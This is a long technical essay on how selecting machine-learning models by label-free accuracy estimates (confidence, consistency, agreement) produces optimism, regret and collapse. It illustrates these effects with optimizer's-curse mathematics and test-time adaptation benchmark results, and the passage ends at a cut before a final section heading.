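# Goodhart effects when models are selected by label-free estimates of their accuracy

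## Choosing among models when there are no labels

Model selection means deciding which of several trained versions of a model to keep. These versions, called configurations, may differ in their hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate), their random seed, or when training stopped. The decision is routine when the developer has labelled data, meaning examples with their correct answers, or labels. The developer sets some of these examples aside, measures every configuration's accuracy on them and keeps the most accurate one.

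Without labels, a developer cannot compute that accuracy. They instead use a label-free score, a number computed from the models' outputs alone, and keep the configuration that scores best, called the winner. The score is a proxy for accuracy. Correct answers raise it, but so do unwarranted confidence, mistakes that several models share, and luck, so choosing the highest score favors all of these. A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a proxy loses its value as a guide because someone selects or trains on it.

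Labels are often missing because the data are new. A classifier trained on labelled photographs may have to work on sketches, or a hospital may want to use a model on images unlike the ones it learned from. Unsupervised domain adaptation handles such cases by training on labelled "source" data and unlabelled "target" data together. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that most papers in this field use the true target labels to choose their checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model during training). This method, called oracle selection, gives experimenters an upper bound on the accuracy they could get by choosing among checkpoints, but it can't be used in practice because the target labels don't exist.

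Choosing a model is harder when the task is beyond the people who would have to supply the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) built a small-scale analogy for this case at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stands for human supervisors and the large one for a future system more capable than they are. In this weak-to-strong training, the student usually ends up better than its supervisor, but with too much training it can start to copy the supervisor's errors, so the stopping point is another configuration to choose. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting with abundant data, that a student stopped early enough can outdo its supervisor. Burns and colleagues called it cheating to use true labels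 to find the stopping point, and they listed estimating a student's error without any labels as an open question. Training methods have since improved. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained only on the weak labels that a filter judges trustworthy often match students trained on true ones, though a developer with a task nobody can grade would have no direct way to confirm such a match.

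### Confidence, consistency, agreement

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be unlabelled inputs and $C$ the number of classes. A configuration assigns probability $p_{ij}$ to class $j$ on input $x_i$, and its prediction $\hat y(x_i)$ is the class with the highest probability.

A confidence score is the mean of the top probabilities:

$$S_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, p_{ij}$$

Many developers select for low entropy instead. The entropy of one prediction, $H(p_i) = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. If a model is calibrated, its mean confidence equals its accuracy by definition. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% probability are right.

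For consistency, the developer alters each input in a way that should not change the right answer (cropping a picture, rewording a question) and counts how often the model's answer survives. With $t$ for the alteration and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i) = \hat y(t(x_i))\big]$$

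One label-free signal of a language model's accuracy comes from sampling several answers to the same question and measuring the share that match the most common answer. The idea is that irrelevant details sway a guess more easily than an answer that rests on the right features. There is some evidence for this at the level of single answers. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined seven signals, including this share, and separated right from wrong majority answers on 100 items with an AUC of 0.833, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the combination was fitted with labels from those same 100 items, under cross-validation, and telling one system's right answers from its wrong ones is a different task from choosing among systems.

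Agreement compares the configuration's answer with a reference answer $r(x_i)$, which may come from another model or from a majority vote:

$$S_{\text{agr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i) = r(x_i)\big]$$

Models that have learned a task tend to agree on the right answer, because there is only one and there are usually several wrong ones. How closely agreement follows accuracy depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Two networks that each err on 10% of inputs will disagree on 20% of them if they never err on the same input, and on none if their mistakes are identical. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and found that the disagreement rate nearly equals the error rate. The error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement.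 They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of all such networks is calibrated, but they did not prove that it will be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate is most needed, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

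Every label-free score has a gap of this kind. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the source data and the unlabelled target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target, unless a further assumption determines the correct labels there. In their example, the source inputs form two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and the target mixes the same two curves in new proportions. One class could have become more common, or certain inputs could have become more common while the probability of each class at any given input stayed the same. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, but the classifier's error rate differs.

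### Optimism and regret

Suppose the developer has $k$ configurations. Write the score of configuration $i$ as

$$S_i = A_i + e_i$$

where $A_i$ is its true accuracy and $e_i$ the error of the score. (An entropy has to be converted to the scale of accuracy before this makes sense.) The error includes the luck of which inputs happened to be in the sample, but it need not be random. Anything about a configuration that moves its score without moving its accuracy goes into $e_i$.

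Let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the configuration with the highest true accuracy. Two quantities matter, and it is easy to run them together. Optimism is $S_w - A_w$, which is just $e_w$: how far the estimate overstates the accuracy of the model the developer kept. Regret is $A_b - A_w$: how much accuracy the developer gave up by keeping that one. Since the winner scored at least as high as the best configuration, $A_w + e_w \ge A_b + e_b$, and rearranging gives

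$$A_b - A_w \;\le\; e_w - e_b$$

Regret can arise only when the score's errors differ between configurations. If the score overstates every configuration by 15 points, then true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% become scores of 85, 90 and 95. The developer still picks the best model but overestimates its accuracy by 15 points. Suppose instead that one configuration is 80% accurate and scores 80, while another is 90% accurate and scores 78. The developer picks the first, which gives zero optimism but 10 points of regret.

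Errors that all configurations share equally therefore do not affect the choice. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a case with noisy training labels that are wrong more often in one direction than in the other. All the candidates then learn the same shifted boundary between the classes, and neither their consensus nor a check against equally noisy labels reveals the shift. The shift does not change the ranking as long as every candidate has it. A candidate without it would score lower, because it would disagree with the consensus where the consensus is wrong.

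### A model that always answers "class 3"

The simplest failure of label-free selection doesn't require any noise. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes and a model predicts class 3 for every input with probability 1. Its accuracy is 10%, but its mean top probability is 100% and its entropy is zero. Its predictions are also 100% consistent when the input is altered, and copies trained from other seeds agree with it on every input if they also always predict class 3.

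Suppose a pool contains a constant model that is 10% accurate with a mean confidence of 100%, and an ordinary model that is 80% accurate with a mean confidence of 75%. Selecting by mean confidence picks the constant model, with an optimism of 90 points and a regret of 70. More unlabelled data will not help, because the error is the same on a million inputs as on a hundred. Musgrave and colleagues mention this failure as the weakness of entropy. The general name for it is collapse, in which a model gives the same or nearly the same answer whatever the input.

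This case does not contradict the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which assumes that the ensemble is calibrated. An ensemble of such copies is not calibrated, because it puts probability 1 on an answer that is right a tenth of the time. However, a developer could not detect this from the scores alone.

Agreement with reference answers from outside models is a better test. If there are ten equally common classes and the reference answers are mostly correct, a model that always predicts class 3 agrees with about 10% of them. The test is weaker when one class dominates. If 90% of the reference answers are class 3, the constant model agrees with 90% of them. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) avoids this problem by computing the agreement rate separately for each class in the reference and then averaging over the classes. The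 constant model then gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other nine, so its average is 10% regardless of how common each class is. The averaging doesn't help if the models that supply the reference have collapsed too.

Developers can easily catch a model that gives the same answer to every input by counting its answers per class. But this check relies on knowing roughly how common the classes are, which is already information about the labels, and milder cases are harder to spot. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* discusses the case of rigid models, such as heavily regularised linear ones, whose predictions hardly depend on the particular training sample. A criterion that favours this stability can favour such models even when those predictions are wrong.

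### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects by mechanism. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection. Causal effects arise when someone intervenes on the system, as when a developer trains a model to raise its own score. Adversarial effects require other agents with their own goals.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the score. In the simplest model, the score is the accuracy plus a normally distributed random error, $S = A + e$. The configuration with the highest score probably has a high $A$, but probably also a lucky $e$, so its score tends to exceed its accuracy. This is the winner's curse, and it occurs even if the score is unbiased for each configuration. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls noisy scores back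 toward typical values, removes this predictable overestimate. It does not necessarily lead to a better choice, because the score contains no more information than before. When the noise has the same distribution for all configurations, the highest scorer remains the best bet.

*K2P* (2026), which covers a method for distilling a teacher model's knowledge into a prompt, illustrates how noise affects selection. The experiment scored 288 candidates, grouped in 24 archives, by their agreement with the teacher's answers. When agreement and accuracy were measured on the same test questions, the candidate with the highest agreement was also the most accurate in 23 archives. When agreement was measured on 80 separate questions, as it would be in practice, that was true in 12. The 23 is somewhat inflated, because a candidate that gets lucky with the shared questions scores higher on both measures.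 The 12 includes only exact matches, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from bad ones. Still, a rate near 80% measured on 80 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is enough to reorder close candidates.

Extremal Goodhart is a different animal. Here the relation between score and accuracy changes in the region where the score is extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as a change of regime, which in the present notation is

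$$A = \begin{cases} S + x & \text{if } S \le a \\ S + y & \text{if } S > a \end{cases}$$

For confidence, $x$ might be a few points either way among ordinary models, while collapsed models lie above some threshold $a$ and have a $y$ of around minus 90 points. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this failure can come without warning, since weak selection may never reach the region where the relation no longer holds. Suppose one configuration in a hundred collapses. A developer who tries five has about a 5% chance of including a collapsed one, and will probably conclude that confidence works well. A developer who tries 500 has a 99% chance of including one, and will then select a collapsed model because its confidence is highest. Trying more configurations has made the result worse, which ordinary noise of equal size across configurations would not do.

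El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish over-optimisation that is merely useless for the goal from over-optimisation that harms it. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails favouring harm. Their result concerns a limit, and a score between 0 and 100% has no infinite tail. The practical counterpart seems to be a pool of models in which most accuracy estimates are off by a point or two and a few are off by ninety.

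### Describing models and choosing among them

A score can correlate well with accuracy across a pool of models and still select a bad one, because the selection depends only on which model scores highest. Musgrave and colleagues describe a hypothetical score that ranks every checkpoint correctly except one with 0% accuracy, which it ranks highest. The correlation is almost perfect, but the developer selects the useless model. They therefore prefer a weighted rank correlation, which gives more weight to checkpoints with a high score or high accuracy. On one of their real tasks, the entropy score has an ordinary rank correlation of 84.5 out of 100 but a weighted one of 24.7, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all share roughly the same top score. For a score based on clustering, the ordinary correlation is 58.5 and the weighted one is 0.0, because the worst checkpoints have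 the highest scores.

How closely disagreement tracks test error also depends on which models are in the pool. Jiang and colleagues report an $R^2$ (the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other) generally above 0.85, but it is nearer 0.7 among only the networks trained with data augmentation, or only those trained without it. Part of the higher figure therefore comes from the difference between these two groups, which doesn't help a developer choose among near-identical configurations.

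An estimator can have a small average error and still pick the wrong model. Garg and colleagues tested their estimators by holding one model fixed and varying the dataset, which measures how well they predict that model's accuracy, not how well they choose among models. On natural variants of ImageNet, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 18 points before recalibration, while their best method missed by less than one. Average confidence could still pick the right model if it missed by the same 18 points for every candidate. If the candidates are only half a point apart, even an estimator that is off by one point can pick the wrong one. *NEX* (2026) tests model selection more directly by ranking variants of language models without access to answers. It reports success at the top of the ranking as well as the correlation with accuracy.

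## How far the winning estimate overstates accuracy

The winner's curse affects even unbiased scores, whose errors $e_i$ average zero over repeated samples. If a developer scores ten configurations and keeps the one with the highest score, the selection alone makes that score overstate accuracy on average. This would not happen if the developer had scored only one configuration. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

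Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a one-line proof. With $w$ for the winner and $b$ for the most accurate configuration, as before,

$$S_w - A_w \;\ge\; S_w - A_b \;\ge\; S_b - A_b$$

The first inequality holds because no configuration is more accurate than $b$, and the second because none scores higher than $w$. The right-hand side is the error of $b$'s score. Luck in the scores doesn't affect which configuration is $b$, so this error averages zero. The left-hand side is the optimism, so average optimism can't be negative. The first two terms differ by the regret, $A_b - A_w$, and the middle term has a non-negative average, so with unbiased scores average regret is never larger than average optimism.

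In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate overshoots the true value by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 with ten options. Equal true values are the worst case, because the winner is then the option with the largest positive error. An option that is clearly better than the others usually wins whatever its error, so its estimate overshoots less on average.

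This protection is weaker than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, their paper gave an average overshoot of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54, attributing the mistake to an error in their simulation. The best option is selected 73% of the time in this example, so an analyst can usually choose correctly and still overestimate the value of the choice.

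### An example with normal errors

In most pools the true accuracies differ as well. Suppose they are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\text{var}(A)$, and the errors are independent of them and normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\text{var}(e)$. What accuracy should a developer expect from a configuration with score $S$?

For two jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line with slope $\text{cov}(A,S)/\text{var}(S)$. Since $S = A + e$ and the error is independent of the accuracy, $\text{cov}(A,S) = \text{var}(A)$ and $\text{var}(S) = \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(e)$. Therefore

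$$E[A \mid S] = \mu + \rho\,(S - \mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{var}(A)}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(e)}$$

Only the fraction $\rho$ of a configuration's lead over the average is real. The rest is error.

The next step is to find how far ahead the winner's score will be. Let $g(k)$ be the average maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for $k = 10$, 2.51 for $k = 100$ and 3.24 for $k = 1{,}000$. The winner's score is on average $g(k)$ standard deviations of $S$ above the mean, and the best true accuracy in the pool is $g(k)$ standard deviations of $A$ above it. This gives

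$$\text{optimism} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma_S\, g(k), \qquad \text{regret} = (\sigma_A - \rho\,\sigma_S)\, g(k)$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the accuracies and the scores.

Suppose accuracies and errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then $\rho$ is one half and $\sigma_S$ is about 2.83 points. The table gives the averages, with scores and accuracies in points above the pool mean.

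| Configurations | Winner's score | Winner's accuracy | Optimism | Best accuracy in pool | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 |

If the average configuration is 75% accurate, the best-scoring of 100 has a score of about 82 and an accuracy of about 78.5%, while the most accurate reaches 80%. Trying more configurations increases both optimism (the gap between the winner's score and its accuracy) and regret (the gap between its accuracy and the best in the pool), but it also increases the winner's accuracy. Under these assumptions, the developer should try as many configurations as is practical, but expect the winner's accuracy to exceed the average by only half as much as its score does.

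The winning estimate's overshoot grows slowly with the number of models compared. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that when equally good models share one validation set, the winner's average overshoot grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of their number, provided that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In the table, each tenfold increase in the pool adds little more than a point to the overshoot.

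### What more unlabelled data can remove

The error of a label-free score has two parts:

$$e_i = c_i + s_i$$

The sampling noise $s_i$ comes from which inputs the developer happened to collect. Its variance is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. The configuration-specific error $c_i$ would remain even with infinitely many inputs.

If a score is a proportion near 80%, such as the share of answers that stay the same when the input is altered, its sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2 points on 400 inputs and 0.2 points on 40,000. If sampling noise is the only error, the larger sample cuts the optimism of the best of 100 configurations from 3.5 points to about 0.05. If configuration-specific error instead makes up half of the error variance in the example, unlimited inputs remove only the half due to sampling noise, leaving about 2.0 points of optimism and 0.9 points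 of regret.

With a labelled validation set, the overstatement comes only from sampling, because each configuration's measured accuracy converges on its true accuracy. The overshoot that de la Pena and colleagues study therefore disappears as the validation set grows. A label-free score converges on $A_i + c_i$, so their guarantee covers only the sampling noise and not the offset $c_i$.

A thorough search can still overfit badly to sampling noise. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with labelled data. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which measures performance on examples left out of training. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only about 30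 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further tuning fitted peculiarities of the sample.

They found the same problem on real data. Their classifier relies on a kernel, a function that measures how alike two inputs are. On 13 benchmark datasets, they compared a simple kernel, which has one scale for all input features, with a flexible kernel, which has a separate scale for each feature. The flexible kernel includes the simple one as a special case, so its best possible setting is at least as good. But the simple kernel had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, while the flexible kernel did on only one. On the "heart" dataset, the flexible kernel improved the selection criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

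In the normal example, more searching never lowers the winner's expected accuracy. Cawley and Talbot's result likely differs because the example draws every new configuration from the same distribution, while a flexible kernel adds many settings that are probably worse than the simple ones. With so many added, a few will look good on a small sample.

Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a selection criterion. A criterion that is always off by about 10 points but hardly varies from sample to sample can lead to better choices than an unbiased, noisy one. This helps label-free scores, which are rarely unbiased, only to the extent that their bias is the same for every configuration. Where $c_i$ differs between configurations, a low-variance score can lead to the same wrong choice every time.

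### Why similar candidates count as fewer

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent. But candidates from one hyperparameter search are usually similar, so a sample that makes one look too accurate will do the same for most of the others.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, an analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate has a 75% chance of picking an overestimate, because that is the chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the estimates always err in the same direction, the chance is 50% and the average overshoot is zero.

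For the cases in between, suppose under the normal model that $k$ equally accurate configurations have errors with a pairwise correlation of $r$. The error they all share doesn't affect which one wins, and the rest has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r}\,\sigma_e$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the whole error. The average overshoot is then $\sqrt{1-r}\,\sigma_e\, g(k)$. With 100 configurations and a correlation of 0.75, this is about $1.25\,\sigma_e$, roughly the same as for six independent configurations, so the effective number of candidates is about six.

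In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured the similarity of pairs of real models as the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. Among 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average similarity was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. Checkpoints from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, were also much more alike than expected by chance.

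A test set can reliably measure more models when the models are similar. Under a standard bound that ignores similarity, a developer can measure 257,397 models on 50,000 labelled images with a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth, assuming each model is 75.6% accurate. Mania and colleagues proved a bound whose main term depends on the number of reference models needed to cover the pool. The pool is covered when every candidate resembles one reference model that is at least as accurate as itself and one that is no more accurate. For 20 configurations from an automated search over network designs, with an average similarity of 97.5%, accounting for similarity allowed 9.9 times as many models as the standard bound.

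Their results concern sampling noise in scores computed with true labels. Without labels, a drawback of similar candidates is that any error they all share stays in the winner's estimate. Smith and Winkler average over many decisions, so shared errors of either sign cancel, but a developer with one pool has no other decisions to cancel the error its candidates share. A second estimator that makes the same error would not reveal it.

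Similarity also offers no protection against a candidate that is unlike the rest, such as a collapsed one.

### When one configuration in a hundred collapses

To take the earlier example of a 1% chance of collapse further, suppose that collapses are independent and that collapsed models, and no others, get a perfect score. A collapsed model then wins whenever the pool contains one. The probability of this is

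$$P(\text{collapsed winner}) = 1 - 0.99^k$$

which is 9.6% for 10 configurations and 63% for 100. If a healthy winner is 80% accurate and a collapsed one 10%, the expected accuracy of the winner is $80 - 70\,P$. It falls from about 73% with 10 configurations to 36% with 100, and with 1,000 it is barely above 10%. A developer who picked one configuration at random, without looking at any score, could expect 79.3%.

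This calculation leaves out the benefit of searching among healthy models. If we include it by assuming that the healthy configurations behave as in the normal example, with a mean accuracy of 80%, the winner's expected accuracy peaks at 79.4% with two configurations and then falls. If only one configuration in a thousand collapses, it peaks at about 81.5% with ten. The benefit of a wider search grows more and more slowly, while the probability of including a collapsed model at first grows almost in proportion to the size of the pool. Because each collapse lowers accuracy by 70 points, even a small risk of one soon outweighs the 2 or 3 points gained by searching.

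A 1% chance of a 90-point error adds only 0.9 points to the average error across the pool, so a low average doesn't rule out errors that large.

### Light tails, heavy tails and dependence

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, huge errors are uncommon but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens to the true goal (here, the accuracy $A$) as selection on a measure (here, the score $S$) becomes stricter, assuming that the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption.

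| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Relation between them | Expected goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Independent | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Normal | Normal, with smaller variance than the goal | Correlated | Keeps rising |
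| Exponential | Power law | Larger errors where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum |

In the third case, strict selection mostly picks candidates with large errors. These errors are unrelated to the goal, so the selected candidates are no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for errors with such thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, a developer should not select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting safely from the top 1%, roughly the same as choosing the best of 100, would take a correlation of 0.99995.

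An error that is independent of accuracy can never make selection worse, on average, than a random pick, no matter how heavy its tail. For any threshold, a more accurate configuration is at least as likely to score above it as a less accurate one with the same distribution of errors. The configurations above the threshold are therefore at least as accurate, on average, as the whole pool. In the collapse example, the winner's expected accuracy falls towards 10% although the pool averages 79.3%. This happens because the configurations with the largest errors are also the least accurate, and heavy tails alone could not cause it.

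The last row of the table is the closest match to collapse. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case where large errors are more likely when the goal is low, and found that strict selection pushes the expected goal down to its minimum. The expected goal reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Selection still makes the expected goal fall without limit in their example, because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst.

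Dependence can also do harm when all the tails are light. For correlated normal quantities, the slope of expected accuracy against score is

$$\frac{\text{var}(A) + \text{cov}(A,e)}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(e) + 2\,\text{cov}(A,e)}$$

With zero covariance, the slope is $\rho$ again. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case benign because accuracy keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between them vanishes among the top candidates. They assume that accuracy varies more than the error does, which guarantees a positive slope. Without this assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, if the accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the errors have one of 4 points, and their correlation is −0.75, the slope is −0.25. The scores then tend to overstate accuracy more for worse models. The best-scoring of 100 configurations has a score 7.1 points above the mean score,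 but its expected accuracy is 1.8 points below the mean accuracy. A negative slope seems quite possible among models that are nearly equally accurate but differ widely in confidence.

None of these theorems covers bounded scores exactly, but they identify two things a developer would want to know about a pool and can't learn from the scores: how large the rare errors are and whether they occur on the worst models.

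### When shrinking the estimate helps

To correct for optimism, the developer can use the formula for $E[A \mid S]$ and report $\mu + \rho(S_w - \mu)$ instead of the winner's score $S_w$. This shrinks the score towards the mean of the pool. In the example with 100 configurations, a lead of 7.1 points becomes 3.5, which is the winner's true lead on average. The developer doesn't need to adjust further for selection, because the formula gives the right expectation for any configuration with that score. Smith and Winkler proved that choosing by such Bayesian estimates removes the expected disappointment. This depends on having the right distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get them.

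With labels, the error in each model's score is sampling noise, and the developer can estimate its variance from the number of examples. Subtracting that from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of the variance of the models' accuracies. Tweedie's formula, an existing correction that de la Pena and colleagues discuss, similarly uses the known noise variance and the observed distribution of scores.

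Without labels, the developer can calculate the variance of $s_i$ but not that of $c_i$. Suppose the scores have a variance of 8 and the sample is so large that sampling noise is negligible. If the accuracies and the configuration-specific errors each have a variance of 4, half of the winner's lead is real. If the accuracies have a variance of 7 and the errors 1, seven eighths of it is real. The developer can't tell from the scores which case holds, and correcting only for sampling noise will shrink the winner's score too little. If the whole pool is overconfident, the developer can't learn $\mu$ from the mean score either.

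If $\rho$ is positive and the same for every configuration, even a perfect correction leaves the winner and the regret unchanged, because a higher score always gives a higher corrected estimate.

Shrinking estimates by different amounts can change their ranking. Suppose two configurations score 86 and 84 in a pool with a mean of 80. If half of the first one's lead over the mean is real and nine tenths of the second's is, the corrected estimates are 83 and 83.6, so the second ranks higher. Unequal shrinkage makes sense if the developer scored the first configuration on fewer inputs, or knows that models of its type tend to be overconfident. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the same idea to collections of experiments, with a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment.

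The simple version of the correction fails for a collapsed model. With a pool mean of 80 and a $\rho$ of one half, it lowers the model's score from 100 to only 90, while the model's accuracy is 10%. A healthy configuration in the example would have to score seven standard deviations above the mean to reach 100, so a Bayesian who allowed for collapse would be nearly certain that a model scoring 100 had collapsed, and would rank it last. To do this, the developer has to know beforehand that models can collapse and what score a collapsed model gets.

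## Choosing the most confident model in test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, models collapse often enough to make selection unreliable even among just eight configurations. The developer trains an image classifier on labelled pictures and deploys it. The classifier then takes a training step on each small batch of unlabelled pictures it has to classify. This is meant to recover the accuracy lost when pictures are noisy, blurred, or drawn instead of photographed.

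Without labels, each step needs an objective that depends only on the model's outputs. TENT, a widely used method, lowers the entropy of the model's own predictions. After a batch of $n$ pictures, it changes the parameters $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Momentum, the other main setting, carries part of the earlier steps over into the current one. TENT updates only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

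TENT minimises entropy because confident predictions are more often right and corrupted pictures produce less confident ones. But each step makes the model more confident in its current answers, right or wrong, and the next step starts from that altered model, so mistakes can build on one another. A model that always answers "class 3" with full confidence would fully minimise TENT's objective. The learning rate and momentum largely determine how far the model drifts towards such a solution over thousands of batches.

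*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* describes these settings as exceedingly difficult to choose, because the effect of each update depends on earlier batches. Researchers have often resorted to oracle selection, which has led to over-optimism about the field's progress, according to *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*.

### Seven methods and eight selectors

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured what happens when the developer has to choose without true labels. They ran seven adaptation methods:

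- TENT, SAR and EATA minimise entropy. SAR and EATA also filter out pictures likely to produce bad updates.
- AdaContrast and RMT train the model to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same picture.
- MEMO takes one picture at a time, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions across altered copies of it, and then resets the model to its original weights.
- LAME adjusts only the model's outputs and has nothing to tune.

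The pictures came from five datasets. CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 artificial corruptions to standard photographs. In DomainNet-126, the shift is from photographs to clipart, sketches and paintings. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as cartoons and origami, and ImageNetV2 is a new collection of ordinary photographs.

Each tuned method had eight configurations, which combined four learning rates (each about a quarter of the one before) with momentum on or off. SAR and EATA had eight more, with random values for their extra settings. Cygert and colleagues repeated every experiment three times and used batches of ten images.

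They then compared eight ways of selecting a configuration. Three need only the models' outputs: lowest entropy, highest consistency, and soft neighbourhood density, a score that is high when a model groups the target pictures into tight clusters. Two use labels from other data, either by measuring accuracy on labelled source pictures or by reusing the settings that worked best on another dataset. The other three use target labels. One measures accuracy on 100 labelled test pictures, one takes the median configuration to represent making no selection, and one is the oracle.

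For TENT on CIFAR100-C, entropy selection picked a configuration with 5.32% accuracy, while the best of the eight configurations reached 60.16% and the model without adaptation reached 53.55%. On ImageNet-C, it picked one with 1.52% accuracy, compared with 31.37% for the best configuration and 17.97% without adaptation. Selecting by consistency also failed for AdaContrast. It picked a configuration with 37.97% accuracy on CIFAR100-C, where the best reached 64.43%, and one with 3.90% on ImageNet-C, where the best reached 33.29%.

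The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five datasets. The unadapted models average 44.2%.

| Method | Entropy | Consistency | Neighbourhood density | Source accuracy | 100 labels | Median | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 16.37 | 47.12 | 42.78 | 46.65 | 47.51 | 45.97 | 48.31 |
| EATA | 13.45 | 46.72 | 40.95 | 47.34 | 49.45 | 45.90 | 50.94 |
| SAR | 25.99 | 46.07 | 46.08 | 46.40 | 48.25 | 46.68 | 48.98 |
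| AdaContrast | 48.81 | 20.71 | 50.85 | 51.15 | 50.99 | 42.55 | 51.20 |
| RMT (without source data) | 45.82 | 42.65 | 46.91 | 47.02 | 48.38 | 45.76 | 48.86 |
| MEMO | 47.28 | 47.74 | 48.26 | 48.42 | 48.23 | 48.29 | 48.86 |

For the three entropy minimisers, choosing a configuration by entropy is, on average, 20 to 32 points worse than taking the median one.

A developer should also consider not adapting the model. On DomainNet-126, the unadapted model is 54.71% accurate, which is better than the best configuration of every tuned method except AdaContrast. Entropy selection is badly suited to detecting when the unadapted model is better, because an entropy minimiser lowers the same number the developer would use to compare the models.

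### When the selector repeats the training objective

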